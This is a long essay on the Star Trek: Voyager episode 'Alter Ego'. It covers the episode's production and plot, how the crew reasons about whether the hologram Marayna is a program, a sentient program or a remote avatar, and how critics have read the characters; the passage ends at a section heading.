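# Star Trek: Voyager's "Alter Ego": falling for a hologram that seems self-aware

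## The episode: its story and how it was made

"Alter Ego" is the fourteenth episode of the third season of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science fiction television series. The network UPN first broadcast it on 15 January 1997. Joe Menosky wrote the script, and Robert Picardo, one of the show's regular actors, directed. In the story, a young officer falls in love with a woman in a computer simulation, and the colleague he asks for help comes to enjoy her company too. A living person on a nearby station has been acting and speaking through her from the start, but the crew first takes her for software with no mind, and later for software that has acquired one.

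### The ship, the crew and the holodeck

The series follows the starship Voyager, stranded so far across the galaxy that the journey home should take about seventy years. Captain Kathryn Janeway has more than a hundred people aboard. They have no familiar ports to stop at, and because the ship keeps moving, they rarely know anyone they meet for long.

Harry Kim is an ensign, the lowest rank of officer, and the other characters treat him as the baby of the ship. He left a girlfriend behind on Earth. Tuvok, the chief of security, is a Vulcan. Vulcans have strong emotions, but they train for decades to master them and try to act on logic alone. Tuvok has a wife and children on his home planet. On Voyager he keeps to himself and spends many of his free hours playing kal-toh, a Vulcan game. When Kim calls it Vulcan chess, Tuvok replies that kal-toh is to chess as chess is to tic-tac-toe. The player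 places thin rods one at a time into a disordered heap. Each rod affects those around it, and a well-chosen move makes part of the heap snap into a regular shape.

Much of the episode happens on the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. The people are holograms, projections that a visitor can talk to and touch, and most of them are only parts of a program. Tuvok calls such a character a "subroutine". The crew's favorite simulation this season is the Paxau Resort. Neelix, the ship's cook and morale officer, based it on a holiday spot popular with his species, the Talaxians. In "Warlord", an episode from November 1996, Kim and his friend Tom Paris, the ship's pilot, find the resort merely all right and add to it until it looks like a tropical island on Earth.

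Fans have sometimes asked why a ship short of supplies keeps a holodeck running. Juliette Harrisson took up the question in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Voyager* (2020), written in early May, when she and many of her readers had been shut in at home for weeks. She answered that the crew needs it for their mental health, because the only other places they have to relax are the mess hall and their own quarters. This also helps explain the plot, since the crew spend evening after evening at the resort, and its staff are among the few new people they can get to know.

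Voyager's crew already has a hologram among its officers, the Doctor, and treats him as a colleague. He began as the Emergency Medical Hologram, meant to fill in when no human physician was available, but the ship has had to run him permanently. An interview with Picardo, who plays him, in *Voyager's Caretaker* (2022) describes what he has become as "an incredibly complex individual". For a long time the Doctor could exist only in sickbay and on the holodeck. By the time of "Alter Ego" he has a mobile emitter, a small device from the twenty-ninth century that he wears on his arm and that projects him wherever he goes.

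### The story

Voyager stops to study an inversion nebula, a cloud threaded with strands of plasma. Such a nebula should burn out within a few years, but this one has lasted for centuries. Kim can barely concentrate on his instruments because he has fallen in love with Marayna, a character at the resort. He asks Tuvok to teach him to suppress the feeling. Tuvok goes to see her, concludes that a relationship with a subroutine is impossible, and prescribes retreat and meditation.

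That evening Neelix gives a luau, a Hawaiian feast, on the holodeck. Tuvok attends only because the captain has all but ordered it. He finds Marayna at a kal-toh board, and the two are still talking after the other guests have gone. Kim, whom Paris has coaxed into coming, sees them together and walks out.

The next day Janeway orders the ship to leave, but the helm does not respond. B'Elanna Torres, the chief engineer, sends Kim away from the repairs because he is distracted. He goes to the holodeck, finds Tuvok and Marayna playing another game, and accuses Tuvok of betraying him. Tuvok points out that Marayna is a subroutine and tells the computer to delete her.

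When Tuvok returns to his quarters, Marayna is there, wearing the Doctor's mobile emitter. He raises the alarm, but she silences it and vanishes before the guards arrive. The senior officers now suspect that a sentient program has seized parts of the ship. Tuvok, Paris and Torres go to the holodeck, where Torres discovers a signal coming from somewhere in the nebula. The resort's waitresses and masked men then attack them, and one woman strangles Torres with a flower garland. Paris ends the attack by shooting the control panel.

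Plasma begins to flare around the ship. Marayna calls the bridge and demands that Tuvok meet her alone on the holodeck, and he agrees. Kim traces the signal, and the crew beams Tuvok to its source.

Tuvok arrives on a small, dim station with one person aboard, an alien who is the real Marayna. She damps the burning plasma so that her people can keep admiring the nebula. To amuse herself, she taps into the computers of passing ships, and she used Voyager's holodeck to appear among its crew. She will spare the ship if Tuvok stays. He answers that he would stay to save it, but that this is not the reason she wants from him. He speaks of his duty and his wife, and urges her to ask for a replacement and go home to her own people. She releases the ship. Later, Tuvok apologizes to Kim and offers to teach him kal-toh. A woman from the resort asks to join them, and both men say no.

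Accounts of the episode disagree about whether Tuvok mentions his wife in the scene on the station. Darren Mooney, in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2016), complains that she never comes up. In Keith DeCandido's plot summary in Reactor's *Star Trek* (2020), Tuvok gives her as one of his reasons for leaving. The fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha agrees, as does ReviewBoy's *Alter Ego*, a long retelling that Jim Wright put online in the week after the broadcast. Mooney seems to have misremembered. The detail matters a little because, without his wife as a reason, Tuvok would be refusing Marayna's offer out of duty alone.

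### Script, direction and broadcast

Stories about a holodeck that turns dangerous were already familiar when Menosky wrote "Alter Ego". They go back, as Mooney notes in the m0vie blog, to the first season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* a decade earlier, and *Voyager* had already made several of its own. The new element in "Alter Ego" is a real person controlling the hologram from outside the ship. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under the review in Reactor, found it refreshing that the "malfunction" was only somebody breaking in. Mooney also liked the idea but thought it came too late. Menosky saves it for the final stretch and spends most of the episode on the familiar kind of story, so a viewer who knew such stories would have made much the same mistake as the crew.

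*Voyager*'s writers used the device again. Mooney points to "Tinker Tenor Doctor Spy", in which aliens watch the ship through the Doctor's eyes, and "Inside Man", in which the Ferengi, another alien species, use a hologram as a spy.

Menosky does not appear to have explained in public what he wanted from the story. The closest account comes from Tim Russ, who plays Tuvok and talked to Menosky about the character before Menosky wrote the story. In the same comments at Reactor, a reader called DS9Continuing remembers reading that the episode was meant, "or at least interpreted", as a metaphor for relationships over the internet, but gives no source and leaves open whether the idea was Menosky's or a viewer's. Mooney, working from the scripts, sees Marayna, who watches Voyager from a fixed post as it passes, as an early example of an interest in how the ship looks to the people it leaves behind.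 That interest runs through later episodes such as "Living Witness" and "Blink of an Eye", and Mooney credits much of it to Menosky, who had tried something similar in "False Profits". This is a reasonable guess about Menosky's habits as a writer, but it is weak evidence about whether he had the internet in mind.

Picardo's part in the production is much better documented because he described it at length to StarTrek.com for its interview series *Trek Directors' School*. He already wanted to direct when he joined *Voyager*. On his previous series, *China Beach*, he had trained and shadowed a couple of directors, but the last season was cut short before he got his turn. The *Star Trek* productions ran an informal directing apprenticeship for actors under executive producer Rick Berman, whose interview in the same interview series lists twelve who went on to direct. One of them, Robert Duncan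 McNeill, who plays Paris, had first directed earlier in the third season, with "Sacred Ground".

The apprentices watched the regular directors on set and then sat with the editors. Picardo found the editing room especially useful because he could see every decision a director had made, each camera position and each take, and the editors would explain why they preferred one take to another. He remembered Rick Kolbe, one of the regular directors, for shooting close-ups on the bridge through a long lens, which made it harder to keep the picture in focus but gave the scenes more urgency.

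Picardo, who plays the holographic Doctor, directed the episode but did not choose its story. He said that cast members who direct are handed a story and tell it as well as they can. The luau called for torches, garlands, floral shirts and a good deal of swimwear, and he worried that the holodeck scenes would look like *The Love Boat*, a light American series set aboard a cruise ship. He also had to direct himself in the Doctor's only scene, at the party, where two women of the resort kiss him. Picardo recalled trying not to "go too crazy with it". He said viewers seemed to enjoy the moment and mostly liked the episode.

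Picardo called "Alter Ego" a pretty good first episode and was very happy with Russ and with Garrett Wang, who plays Kim. He also said that, apart from the kissing, the story "wasn't a whole lot of fun to direct", but he did not list his reasons. He much preferred his second episode, "One Small Step", from the sixth season, which is about an early mission to Mars and had what he called a great emotional arc.

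He did not direct a third episode. By his account, he had less trouble with either script than with the job itself. Every department brought him questions, 150 an hour by his estimate, and he worked fifteen or sixteen hours a day. He missed the free time that actors have between scenes. He thought he would probably have continued if he had started in his thirties, but he was in his mid-forties. When Reactor published its review in 2020, the two *Voyager* episodes were his only directing credits.

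Sandra Nelson plays Marayna, both as the woman at the resort and, under alien make-up, as the woman on the station. Picardo, the director, remembered her vulnerability most and still recalled how good her audition had been. DeCandido, who had admired Nelson in a later role in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, thought her the weak link here, "perfectly okay" but without the spark of the best holodeck characters. The part is awkward by design, because for most of the episode Nelson has to pass for a pleasant piece of resort software while playing someone who is desperate for company. Harrisson found Marayna compelling and noticed that her questions to Tuvok about friendship sound different on a second viewing. Wang had the flu during filming, which DeCandido suspects helped him look miserable.

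"Alter Ego" was made before "Fair Trade" but aired after it, and nobody adjusted either episode to fit. In "Fair Trade", Neelix, who has served as the ship's guide, reaches the edge of the space he knows, and the closing shot shows Voyager heading into the Nekrit Expanse, a vast and unfamiliar region. In "Alter Ego", the next episode to air, the ship sits beside a nebula and no one mentions the Expanse. Mooney, who thinks "Alter Ego" also comes first in the story's chronology, calls this sloppy and compares it unfavorably with *Deep Space Nine*, whose producers took more care when they placed an unrelated story between the halves of a two-part one.

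The swap in episode order doesn't affect Marayna's story, but it meant that audiences had already met Vorik in "Fair Trade" when Menosky's script was supposed to introduce him. Vorik, a young Vulcan engineer played by Alexander Enberg, turns up at the luau in a garland and has reserved a table with a lake view for himself and Torres, who praised the view five days earlier and has forgotten doing so. Wright, writing for ReviewBoy that January, took Vorik's sudden prominence as a sure sign that the writers were about to kill him. They had in fact created him for "Blood Fever", an episode later that season, and his attentions to Torres at the party prepare for it.

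## What the crew takes Marayna to be, and why it is wrong

Marayna could be an ordinary program, a sentient program or an avatar. An ordinary program would be a resort character that runs on Voyager's computer and has no mind, which is what Tuvok means by a subroutine. A sentient program would run on the same computer but have become self-aware. An avatar would be only an image, controlled by an operator somewhere else. The crew thinks Marayna is an ordinary program until she turns up in Tuvok's quarters, then a sentient one until Torres finds the signal from the nebula.

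When the officers decide that Marayna is sentient, they are right that there is a mind behind her but wrong about where it is. They still assume that whatever speaks through her must be inside their own computer.

### The clues in order

The earliest clue comes when Kim takes Tuvok to the resort and asks Neelix where Marayna is. Neelix designed the place, but in Wright's retelling at ReviewBoy, he says he has never heard of her. After Kim describes her, he recalls an entertainment director who is out teaching Kes, the Doctor's assistant, to hydrosail. DeCandido counts this as the first sign that Marayna is more than she seems. It best fits her being an avatar, since no crew member would have designed a stranger's creation. But the clue is weak, because Kim and Paris had added to the program, and at the luau Neelix can't remember whether he made one of his own figures that large.

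On the same visit, Kes mentions that Vulcans play kal-toh for entertainment, and by evening Marayna has a board. An ordinary program might do the same by looking up the game. She plays like a beginner, trying to place the rods symmetrically, and Tuvok corrects her. A person who had just read the rules might make that mistake, but so might a character written to give a guest something to explain.

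Her remarks about Tuvok are harder to attribute to an ordinary program. He has come to the party in uniform and refused every garland. Marayna tells him that this is a silent protest at having to be there, and that it makes everyone notice how apart he is. To see this, she has to infer a motive he has not stated from his clothes, his refusals and the captain's near-order to attend. Later she compares Vulcan self-control to hydrosailing, in which the rider only feels in control of the wind and waves. Tuvok admits that the observation is astute and that he can see why Kim is so taken with her.

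All this suggests that Marayna isn't an ordinary program, but it doesn't show whether she is a sentient program or an avatar. The same is true of her questions about friendship, since a sentient program could be lonely too.

The crew's mistake is also somewhat understandable at this stage, because a charming hologram is not very unusual on a starship. Holodeck characters are supposed to be good company. Paris tells Kim that everyone has fallen for one, and Wright recalls that Riker, first officer of the *Enterprise* in *The Next Generation*, fell for a hologram called Minuet.

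Marayna's return after Tuvok deletes her is much stranger. A saved copy of an ordinary character might run again if somebody started it, but it would have no reason to leave the resort and look for him. Marayna explains that she moved herself from the holodeck to sickbay and then into the Doctor's mobile emitter. A sentient program would escape this way, and she is still pretending to be one. In dialogue Mooney quotes on the m0vie blog, she warns Tuvok, "You can't just delete me!" Deleting the image does nothing to the woman on the station, so the warning is true in a way he can't yet know. But it also encourages him to keep thinking of her as software.

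Marayna then silences the intruder alarm. A resort character should have no access to the ship's security system, so this is further evidence that she isn't an ordinary program, and she now seems to have caused the helm failure too. But again, either a sentient program or an outside intruder could have done this.

When the senior officers meet, Kim gives the first real clue to Marayna's location by saying that he never saw her before the ship reached the nebula. That timing makes sense if she is an avatar whose operator lives there, but it is a coincidence if she is a program that became sentient by itself, unless something in the nebula triggered the change. Kim does suggest that the ship's troubles may be connected to its location, but the officers still settle on a sentient program as the most likely culprit.

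The officers had one more piece of evidence that nobody connected with Marayna. The nebula should have burned out centuries earlier. They had watched a strand of its plasma catch fire and go out without igniting the rest, and by the next day they had detected a damping field whose source they could not find. Chakotay, the first officer, hoped to copy the effect to prevent explosions in starship engines. The crew treated the field as a natural curiosity. If they had considered that someone might be keeping the nebula from burning out, they would have found it much easier to explain a stranger who appeared when they arrived.

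At the holodeck's control panel, Torres finds that a subspace signal, *Star Trek*'s faster-than-light radio, connects the holodeck computer directly to a source in the nebula. According to Wright, Janeway then realizes that the woman at the resort has been an alien probe. The signal shows only that Marayna is controlled from outside. Another machine could have been running her as mindlessly as Voyager's computer runs the waitresses. Her conversation makes that unlikely, and Tuvok rules it out when he beams across and finds a living person.

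### Tuvok's argument

Tuvok tells Kim that his infatuation can end only in a relationship or in tragedy. Since a relationship with a subroutine is impossible, all he can do is limit the damage. He doesn't spell out every step, but the reasoning seems to be this:

1. A relationship needs a partner with a mind.
2. A subroutine has no mind.
3. Marayna is a subroutine.
4. Therefore nobody can have a relationship with Marayna.

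The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is false. Tuvok assumes it because he meets Marayna on the holodeck, among the staff of a resort program, and everyone else there is a subroutine. That is a sensible first guess, but he never checks it, even though Neelix has just failed to recognize her name and the holodeck's controls could have shown him where she came from. When Torres finally examines the controls, she finds the signal quickly.

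Tuvok also continues to treat Marayna as an ordinary program after his own experience has begun to suggest otherwise. By the time Kim finds them at their second game, Tuvok has spent most of an evening with her and praised her insight. He still insists, in front of her, that he is only playing against a computer.

Tuvok's premise was false, but he was probably right that Kim's hopes were doomed, because Marayna wanted Tuvok instead. His argument did not rest on her preferences, though, and it would have ruled out his own friendship with her just as firmly.

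### The Doctor as a counterexample

Tuvok's second premise also has a problem. If "subroutine" covers any hologram that the ship's computer runs, the premise implies that the Doctor, who is a hologram too, has no mind. That is hard to reconcile with the crew treating him as a colleague.

Tuvok could reply that by "subroutine" he means only a simple program. The Doctor is a complex program that has run for years and learned a great deal, while a resort hostess is a simple background character. On that reading the second premise is plausible, perhaps even true by definition. But the third premise then needs much more support. Tuvok would have to show that Marayna is a simple program, not just a hologram, and her conversation suggests she isn't simple. So the argument seems sound only if "subroutine" means "hologram" when he classifies Marayna and "mindless program" when he draws the conclusion.

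By accepting the Doctor, the crew had already given up, at least in practice, the rule that programs are never people. They might be wrong about him too, since their acceptance doesn't prove that he has a mind.

The crew slowly stopped seeing the Doctor as only a hologram, though never completely. In the first-season episode "Eye of the Needle", crew members complain about his manner, and Janeway considers having him reprogrammed. Kes objects that he is aware of himself and able to learn. Janeway answers that he is only a hologram, but after thinking it over, she goes to sickbay and asks him what he would like. He asks for control over his off switch.

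Two seasons after "Alter Ego", Janeway wavers again. *Latent Image* (2021), a Tor.com recap of the episode of that name, describes how she compares the Doctor to a faulty replicator, one of the machines that make the crew's food. Seven of Nine, a crew member who is part machine, asks whether Janeway would disregard her wishes in the same way. Janeway then reactivates the Doctor and offers to tell him the truth about his lost memories.

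Tuvok later argues the opposite position. In "Author, Author", from the final season, a publisher named Broht releases a draft of the Doctor's novel against his wishes, claiming that a hologram has no rights. Tuvok argues before an arbitrator for the Doctor's rights as an artist, and Broht replies that the Doctor is merely a program, according to the site's recap, *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Author Author* (2021). Tuvok had told Kim nearly the same thing about Marayna. Wright thought he saw the change beginning in the last scene of "Alter Ego", where Tuvok calls after the resort woman he has just turned away. He took this as a small step toward treating holograms with courtesy, though one polite moment may be weak evidence of a change.

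### Why Moriarty comes to mind

After Marayna escapes deletion and silences an alarm, the officers can no longer believe she is an ordinary program. They suspect she is sentient because they know of an earlier case. Chakotay has searched the Starfleet database and found that a holodeck character once took over the *Enterprise*. Kim remembers the case from Starfleet Academy, where cadets study it.

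The character was Professor Moriarty, the enemy of Sherlock Holmes. In "Elementary, Dear Data", a 1988 episode of *The Next Generation*, two officers play detectives on the holodeck. One of them, Data, is an android who has memorized all the Holmes stories and solves the mysteries at once. His friend Geordi La Forge therefore asks the computer for an opponent who can defeat Data, when he meant to say Holmes. The result is a Moriarty who is clever enough to challenge an android and has access to the ship's computer. Moriarty realizes that he is in a simulation, gains access to the controls that stabilize the ship, and asks for a life outside. Captain Picard stores his program and promises to bring him back if anyone finds a way to give him one.

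"Ship in a Bottle" (1993) continues the story when a crewman accidentally reactivates Moriarty. Moriarty traps Picard and Data in a simulation of the *Enterprise*, where he appears to walk out of the holodeck unharmed and demands the same freedom for the woman he loves. Picard unknowingly gives him the real ship's command codes. Data realizes they are in a simulation when he notices La Forge using the wrong hand. Picard then deceives Moriarty with another simulation, in which Moriarty believes he has left the ship.

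The resemblance to Marayna is obvious, since both are holograms who appear to know what they are and who seize the ship to get something they want. A documented case with both features is very persuasive to officers who need an explanation quickly. It shows that a hologram can become sentient and dangerous, but not that this is the most likely explanation whenever a hologram is clever and dangerous, because an intruder with access to the computer could produce the same scenes.

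Marayna differed from Moriarty in ways that might have made the crew more cautious about the comparison. Moriarty was known to have come from La Forge's careless request, and nobody on Voyager had made a similar one. Moriarty also wanted to leave the holodeck, as Mooney points out, whereas Marayna wants Tuvok. Later, when she can dictate terms to the whole ship, she summons him back to the resort and proposes that it be their place.

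Voyager's own history offers closer parallels than the famous case from another ship that the officers bring up. In "Heroes and Demons", from the first season, the crew accidentally brings aboard a life-form made of light, which enters a holodeck story and makes people disappear, starting with Kim. In "Lifesigns", from the second, the Doctor gives a gravely ill patient named Denara Pel a temporary holographic body while her own lies in sickbay. Wright and DeCandido both mention Pel when they discuss Marayna. Pel's mind is in the ship's computer at the time, so she is not quite an avatar in Marayna's sense, but she is a hologram with a living person behind her. Together, the two cases show most of what the officers needed to know, that an outsider can get into the holodeck and that a holographic woman can be somebody with a body elsewhere.

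### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the crew could learn only so much about what Marayna is from her cleverness. Suppose that before she does anything odd, a careful officer gives a 90% chance that she is an ordinary program, 5% that she is a sentient program and 5% that she is an avatar. These starting probabilities are the officer's priors.

The officer then considers Marayna's reading of Tuvok's motives, her return after deletion and the silenced alarm. Suppose the probability of seeing all three is 0.01 if she is an ordinary program and 0.5 under either of the other explanations. The officer can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, by first multiplying each prior by the matching figure. This gives 0.009 for the ordinary program and 0.025 for each of the others. Dividing each result by their total, 0.059,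 gives the revised probabilities.

The next piece of evidence is the outside link. The officer might put the chance of finding one at 0.01 if Marayna is any kind of program on the ship, and at 0.9 if she is an avatar. Multiplying and dividing as before gives the last column.

| Explanation | Prior | After her behavior | After the outside link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary program | 90% | 15% | 0.4% |
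| Sentient program | 5% | 42% | 1.1% |
| Avatar | 5% | 42% | 98.5% |

Marayna's behavior nearly rules out an ordinary program, but it doesn't show whether she is a sentient program or a person at a distance. More brilliant remarks wouldn't help if each is equally likely from either one. The link helps distinguish them because it is evidence about what causes her behavior, which is where the two explanations differ.

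The result depends on the figures. An officer who has met many delightful holograms might put the chance of such behavior from an ordinary program at 0.1 instead of 0.01. An ordinary program would then still be the more likely explanation, at 64%. The 0.1 estimate is much too high once Marayna has silenced an alarm, but it is reasonable for the evening of the luau, when the crew had only her conversation to go on.

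If none of the senior officers at the meeting thinks of the avatar, they have only the two kinds of program to consider. With the original figures, the same behavior then makes a sentient program about 74% likely. "Most likely a sentient computer programme", as Mooney quotes Chakotay, is a reasonable inference from that incomplete list. Finding the outside link would not change the 74%, because the link has a probability of 0.01 under both explanations. An officer would have to notice that something very improbable had happened under either explanation, and go back and add to the list. To her credit, Janeway does so at once.

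She might have done it sooner if the officers had considered that Marayna could be an avatar and given proper weight to Kim's remark that Marayna appeared only when they reached the nebula. I put the chance of that timing at 0.1 for an ordinary program, 0.2 for a sentient one, since something in the nebula might have woken her, and 0.9 for an avatar. Starting from the middle column of the table, the probability of an avatar rises to about 79% before anyone goes near the control panel. I would not rely on the exact figure, but the timing was good evidence, and the officers already had it.

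The crew went to the holodeck to deal with what they mistakenly thought was only a program, and Torres found the signal while she was there.

### Later variants on *Voyager*

In "Tinker, Tenor, Doctor, Spy" (1999), which Menosky also scripted, an alien spying through the Doctor takes his daydreams for real events, so this time the person at a distance makes the mistake. In "Inside Man" (2000), the crew trusts a hologram of Reginald Barclay, an engineer on Earth who has worked to bring them home, without knowing that the Ferengi intercepted and reprogrammed it before it reached the ship. The Doctor grows suspicious, mostly because the hologram is rude to him, but a diagnostic finds nothing wrong. DeCandido, in *Inside Man*, thinks the crew's trust is reasonable, given how much the real Barclay has done for them. At the end of the episode, they still don't know what went wrong with the hologram.

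## What Kim and Tuvok are attached to, and how critics have read it

Someone who falls for a holodeck character may be attached to an appearance, a way of talking or a person. Marayna offered all three, because the alien behind her chose the face and did the talking herself. To work out which mattered to Kim and which to Tuvok, we can ask what each man would still want if one were missing and the other two remained.

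According to Memory Alpha, the fourth edition of the *Star Trek Encyclopedia* describes Marayna as a holographic character who became a conduit for an unnamed alien woman. This would complicate the test, because if the resort hostess existed before the alien took her over, Kim may at first have fallen for software. But Kim never saw Marayna before the ship reached the nebula, and Neelix did not know her name. Those details better fit Memory Alpha's own account, in which the alien linked herself to the holodeck and appeared there as a character.

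### Kim's infatuation

Early in the episode, the bridge crew smirk when Tuvok says he can appreciate the nebula without emotion, but Kim doesn't. When Kim goes to Tuvok for help after his shift, he has known Marayna for only a couple of days. He describes her as part of the resort program, so he already believes that no person is involved, but he still has feelings for her.

The full Vulcan discipline takes decades, so Tuvok offers Kim a quicker method, which is to analyze the feeling. In Wright's retelling at ReviewBoy, Tuvok treats Kim's lost sleep, lost appetite and wandering attention as predictable signs of love at first sight, for which Vulcans have a name. Harrisson notes at Doux Reviews that they also have a word for annoyance at third parties who fail to appreciate the beloved. Tuvok's theory is that an emotion loses its power once a person recognizes it for what it is. Because his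 diagnosis concerns only Kim's state, it still holds after Marayna turns out to be a person.

Tuvok expects the feeling to fade if Kim stays away from Marayna, but Paris thinks that staying away is denial. When he finds Kim meditating by candlelight, Paris treats falling for a hologram as something that just happens and advises him to keep to his normal routine instead of hiding in his quarters. Kim gives neither method a fair trial, since he meditates for only part of an evening and then goes to the party after all. A reader at Reactor suspected that everyone would have been happier if Kim had asked Paris for advice in the first place.

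Marayna's looks clearly matter to Kim. When he brings Tuvok to meet her, she puts Kim's hand on her calf to show him how hydrosailing has tightened the muscle, and he can barely speak. But he probably enjoyed her company too, since he had already spent all his free time with her and put up with hydrosailing, which he dislikes.

Mooney, on the m0vie blog, asks what, as far as Kim knows, would stop him from duplicating Marayna's program. If Kim wanted only a face and a way of talking, a copy would supply both, and Tuvok could keep playing kal-toh with the original. Kim never considers this. He behaves as people do about another person, as though there were only one Marayna and Tuvok had stolen her attention.

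Kim is jealous over Marayna as if she were a person, but he doesn't otherwise treat her as one. When Tuvok erases her, Kim stays angry with Tuvok, but in Wright's retelling he makes no attempt to get her back. If he thought he had just watched someone die, he would surely do more than walk out. He may never have had to decide whether she is a person. He also doesn't meet the woman on the station, so we don't learn whether he would have cared for her.

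### Tuvok's interest

Tuvok wants conversation. At the luau, Marayna guesses that playing kal-toh alone must get predictable, and he calls her perceptive. When he tells her the game is not about beauty, she insists the shape he has made is beautiful anyway. Late in the evening, she says she would like him to admire and respect her as he does Kim. When she becomes more intimate, he gets up to leave. She asks about the next day and he says maybe, and he does come back.

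The hostess's appearance seems to matter little to Tuvok. On the station he finds a woman who looks nothing like her, and he tells the woman that there is much about her worth getting to know. Wright thought he was, if anything, more intrigued by her than by the image. This doesn't settle whether Tuvok had valued the conversation or the person, since he found both on the station. While he thought she was a program, he could still admire her remarks, as a chess player might admire a computer's good move. It is harder to see how he could have respected her as he told her he respected Kim, for his intelligence and integrity, because something without a mind has no integrity.

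In a *Cinefantastique* interview that Mooney quotes, Tim Russ recalled telling Menosky that Tuvok should be interested in Marayna intellectually without looking romantically attracted. "He sticks to his wife," Russ said. Tuvok does mention his wife on the station, contrary to Mooney's recollection, so the episode apparently followed Russ's request.

Viewers did not all see what Russ intended. Harrisson thinks that Tuvok and Marayna both develop feelings, as far as Vulcans ever do, and DeCandido at Reactor calls the episode a "low-key romance". Tuvok's own denials don't help much here, because he can evidently be attached to someone while denying that he feels anything. In the second-season episode "Innocence", a child asks him whether having no feelings means that Vulcans don't love their children. He replies, according to TrekCore's *Innocence Quotes*, that his attachment to his own children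 "cannot be described as an emotion".

Tuvok's actions are better evidence. He has known Marayna for about a day, enjoys her company enough to return, and gives it up when his marriage and duty require it. That looks like the start of a friendship, and "romance" describes her feelings better than his.

### The deletion

When Kim finds Tuvok and the hologram at their second game, he says, "Now I know why you told me to keep off the holodeck." Readers at Reactor disagreed about this outburst. One called it "overblown, gross and possessive", since Kim was a grown man who had walked in on a board game. Another replied that Kim had reason to feel betrayed because Tuvok knew how he felt.

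Kim has no claim on Marayna. If she is a program, he can have another, and if she is a person, she can play games with whomever she likes. He has a stronger complaint against Tuvok, who told him to stay away from her and then spent an evening and part of the next day with her, apparently without telling Kim.

Kim's grievance is with Tuvok, so he is unmoved when Tuvok responds as if the quarrel were about Marayna. Tuvok calls her non-sentient to her face, says he won't let a subroutine come between him and Kim, and has her deleted while she is still asking what he is doing.

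Harrisson finds the gesture "rather sweet", since Tuvok is trying to repair a working relationship he values. If Tuvok was right that Marayna was a mindless program, it is hard to object, because he would have owed her nothing.

But Tuvok was not entitled to be so sure. Under the invented figures in the worked example above, an officer who expects ordinary holograms to be quite charming would still give Marayna nearly a one in five chance of being a sentient program after the luau. Deleting a sentient program could kill it, and Tuvok took that risk to calm a colleague. It would have been much safer to end the program, as he had when he left the night before, and look into the matter later. That would have been the better choice even if the chance of sentience were only one in a hundred.

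Since Marayna was a person on a station, the deletion did her little damage. It cut a connection that she soon restored, which was roughly as bad as hanging up on her. Tuvok's words probably hurt more. She had spent an evening opening up to him and then had to listen while he told another man that nobody was there. Wright describes her as visibly taken aback. She is fairly forgiving, though, and when she next sees Tuvok, she supposes that he did it for Kim's sake.

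Tuvok can't have meant to insult a person he didn't know existed, and Marayna had deliberately hidden her existence from him. He is more to blame for not checking. He apologizes at the end of the episode, but to Kim rather than Marayna.

### The station

When Marayna summons Tuvok back to the empty resort, she tells him that he no longer needs to pretend with her. He replies that he isn't pretending, and that she has already seen all there is. She has misjudged him too, and Mooney suggests this is because she meets the crew only on the holodeck, where looking in is like walking into somebody's fantasies. Tuvok had not wanted to come to the party, so he was unlikely to be living out a fantasy, but she may well have assumed that anyone she met there was pretending, as she was.

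On the station, Tuvok offers to stay for the sake of the ship. This makes Marayna furious, even though it should be a victory for her. In Wright's version, she says, "I want you to want to stay here."

The threat gives Tuvok enough reason to stay whether or not he likes her, so if he stayed, she would learn only that he cares about his ship. To find out whether he wants to stay, she has to withdraw the threat and let him choose, and then he may leave. Tuvok tells her that if she cares about him, she will let him and the ship go. She agrees to let them go, and he leaves.

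Marayna wants Tuvok to choose her company freely, which an ordinary hologram could never have done for Kim. A hostess run by the ship's computer is friendly because somebody designed her to be, and she can't decide that she would rather be elsewhere. Marayna was able to decide that about Kim, and in effect did when she turned to Tuvok.

Marayna had also taken choices away from both men well before she threatened anybody. Kim agreed to flirt with a character in a program, not with a stranger who was studying him, and when he touched her calf he did not know that a real person controlled the character. Tuvok might have enjoyed talking with an alien scientist, or he might have called security, but he never got to choose. She knew who they were and could read the ship's records, while they did not know she existed. She seems to have been sincere when she talked to Tuvok about loneliness, but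 that doesn't make up for the deception, because he could not take her words seriously while he thought they came from a computer.

She might have done better to hail the ship honestly on the day it arrived. Chakotay wanted to know how the burning plasma was going out, and she could have told him. DeCandido wonders why nobody asks her for the technology, even at the end. A reader named Rick answered that leaving quickly was wise because she had just threatened to kill everyone aboard. That is probably right about the end of the story, but the crew would have had good reason to talk to her if she had hailed them at the start.

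### Stalker or lonely woman

Paramount advertised the episode under the headline "FATAL ATTRACTION", after the 1987 thriller in which a woman terrorizes a married man who has had a brief affair with her. Russ made the same comparison in an interview with *Star Trek: Monthly*. Mooney quotes him and objects to what it implies. He sees Marayna as a hackneyed stereotype, the clever woman who goes mad over a man she has only just met. He also points out that Kim's attraction is unreturned and Tuvok is isolated, but neither tries to murder a ship full of people.

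Marayna's isolation is an answer to this within the story. Kim has a friend at his door within hours of going into retreat, and Tuvok has to work at avoiding company, but Marayna has nobody on her station. But Mooney mainly objects to what the writers chose to do with a lonely woman, and her isolation doesn't answer that, because the writers invented it. They could have let her plead with the crew, or hold the ship in place without endangering it. They also rushed her story. One Reactor reader blamed the 45-minute format for making her go "from charming to crazy to reasonable at breakneck speed".

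DeCandido and Harrisson were much more sympathetic in 2020. Harrisson finds Marayna's motives plausible and easy to relate to. DeCandido thinks the story starts out being about a callow young man and becomes a sad one about two very lonely people who both chose the lives that isolate them. He especially likes the way Russ, as Tuvok, urges Marayna to ask for a way out, because Tuvok is stranded on Voyager and can't ask for one himself.

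The pandemic may partly explain this reading. A reader, denise_l, commented under DeCandido's review that, after the previous few months, she found it much easier to identify with Marayna than she had as a child. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Wright had already put loneliness at the center of the episode in January 1997.

Mooney agrees that loneliness would have been the best subject for the episode, but he doesn't think Menosky wrote about it. By his account, the producers did not want the crew to seem depressed by their isolation, and nobody connects Kim's romance to Libby, the girlfriend he left on Earth. He is persuasive about Kim but less so about Tuvok, whose solitude comes up in nearly every scene he has with Marayna. The station scene also goes against the stereotype. Tuvok talks to Marayna, takes her unhappiness seriously and suggests what she might do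 about it, whereas the woman in *Fatal Attraction* ends up dead. Marayna's threats are as crude as Mooney says, but they take up a small part of the story.

### Marayna and the internet

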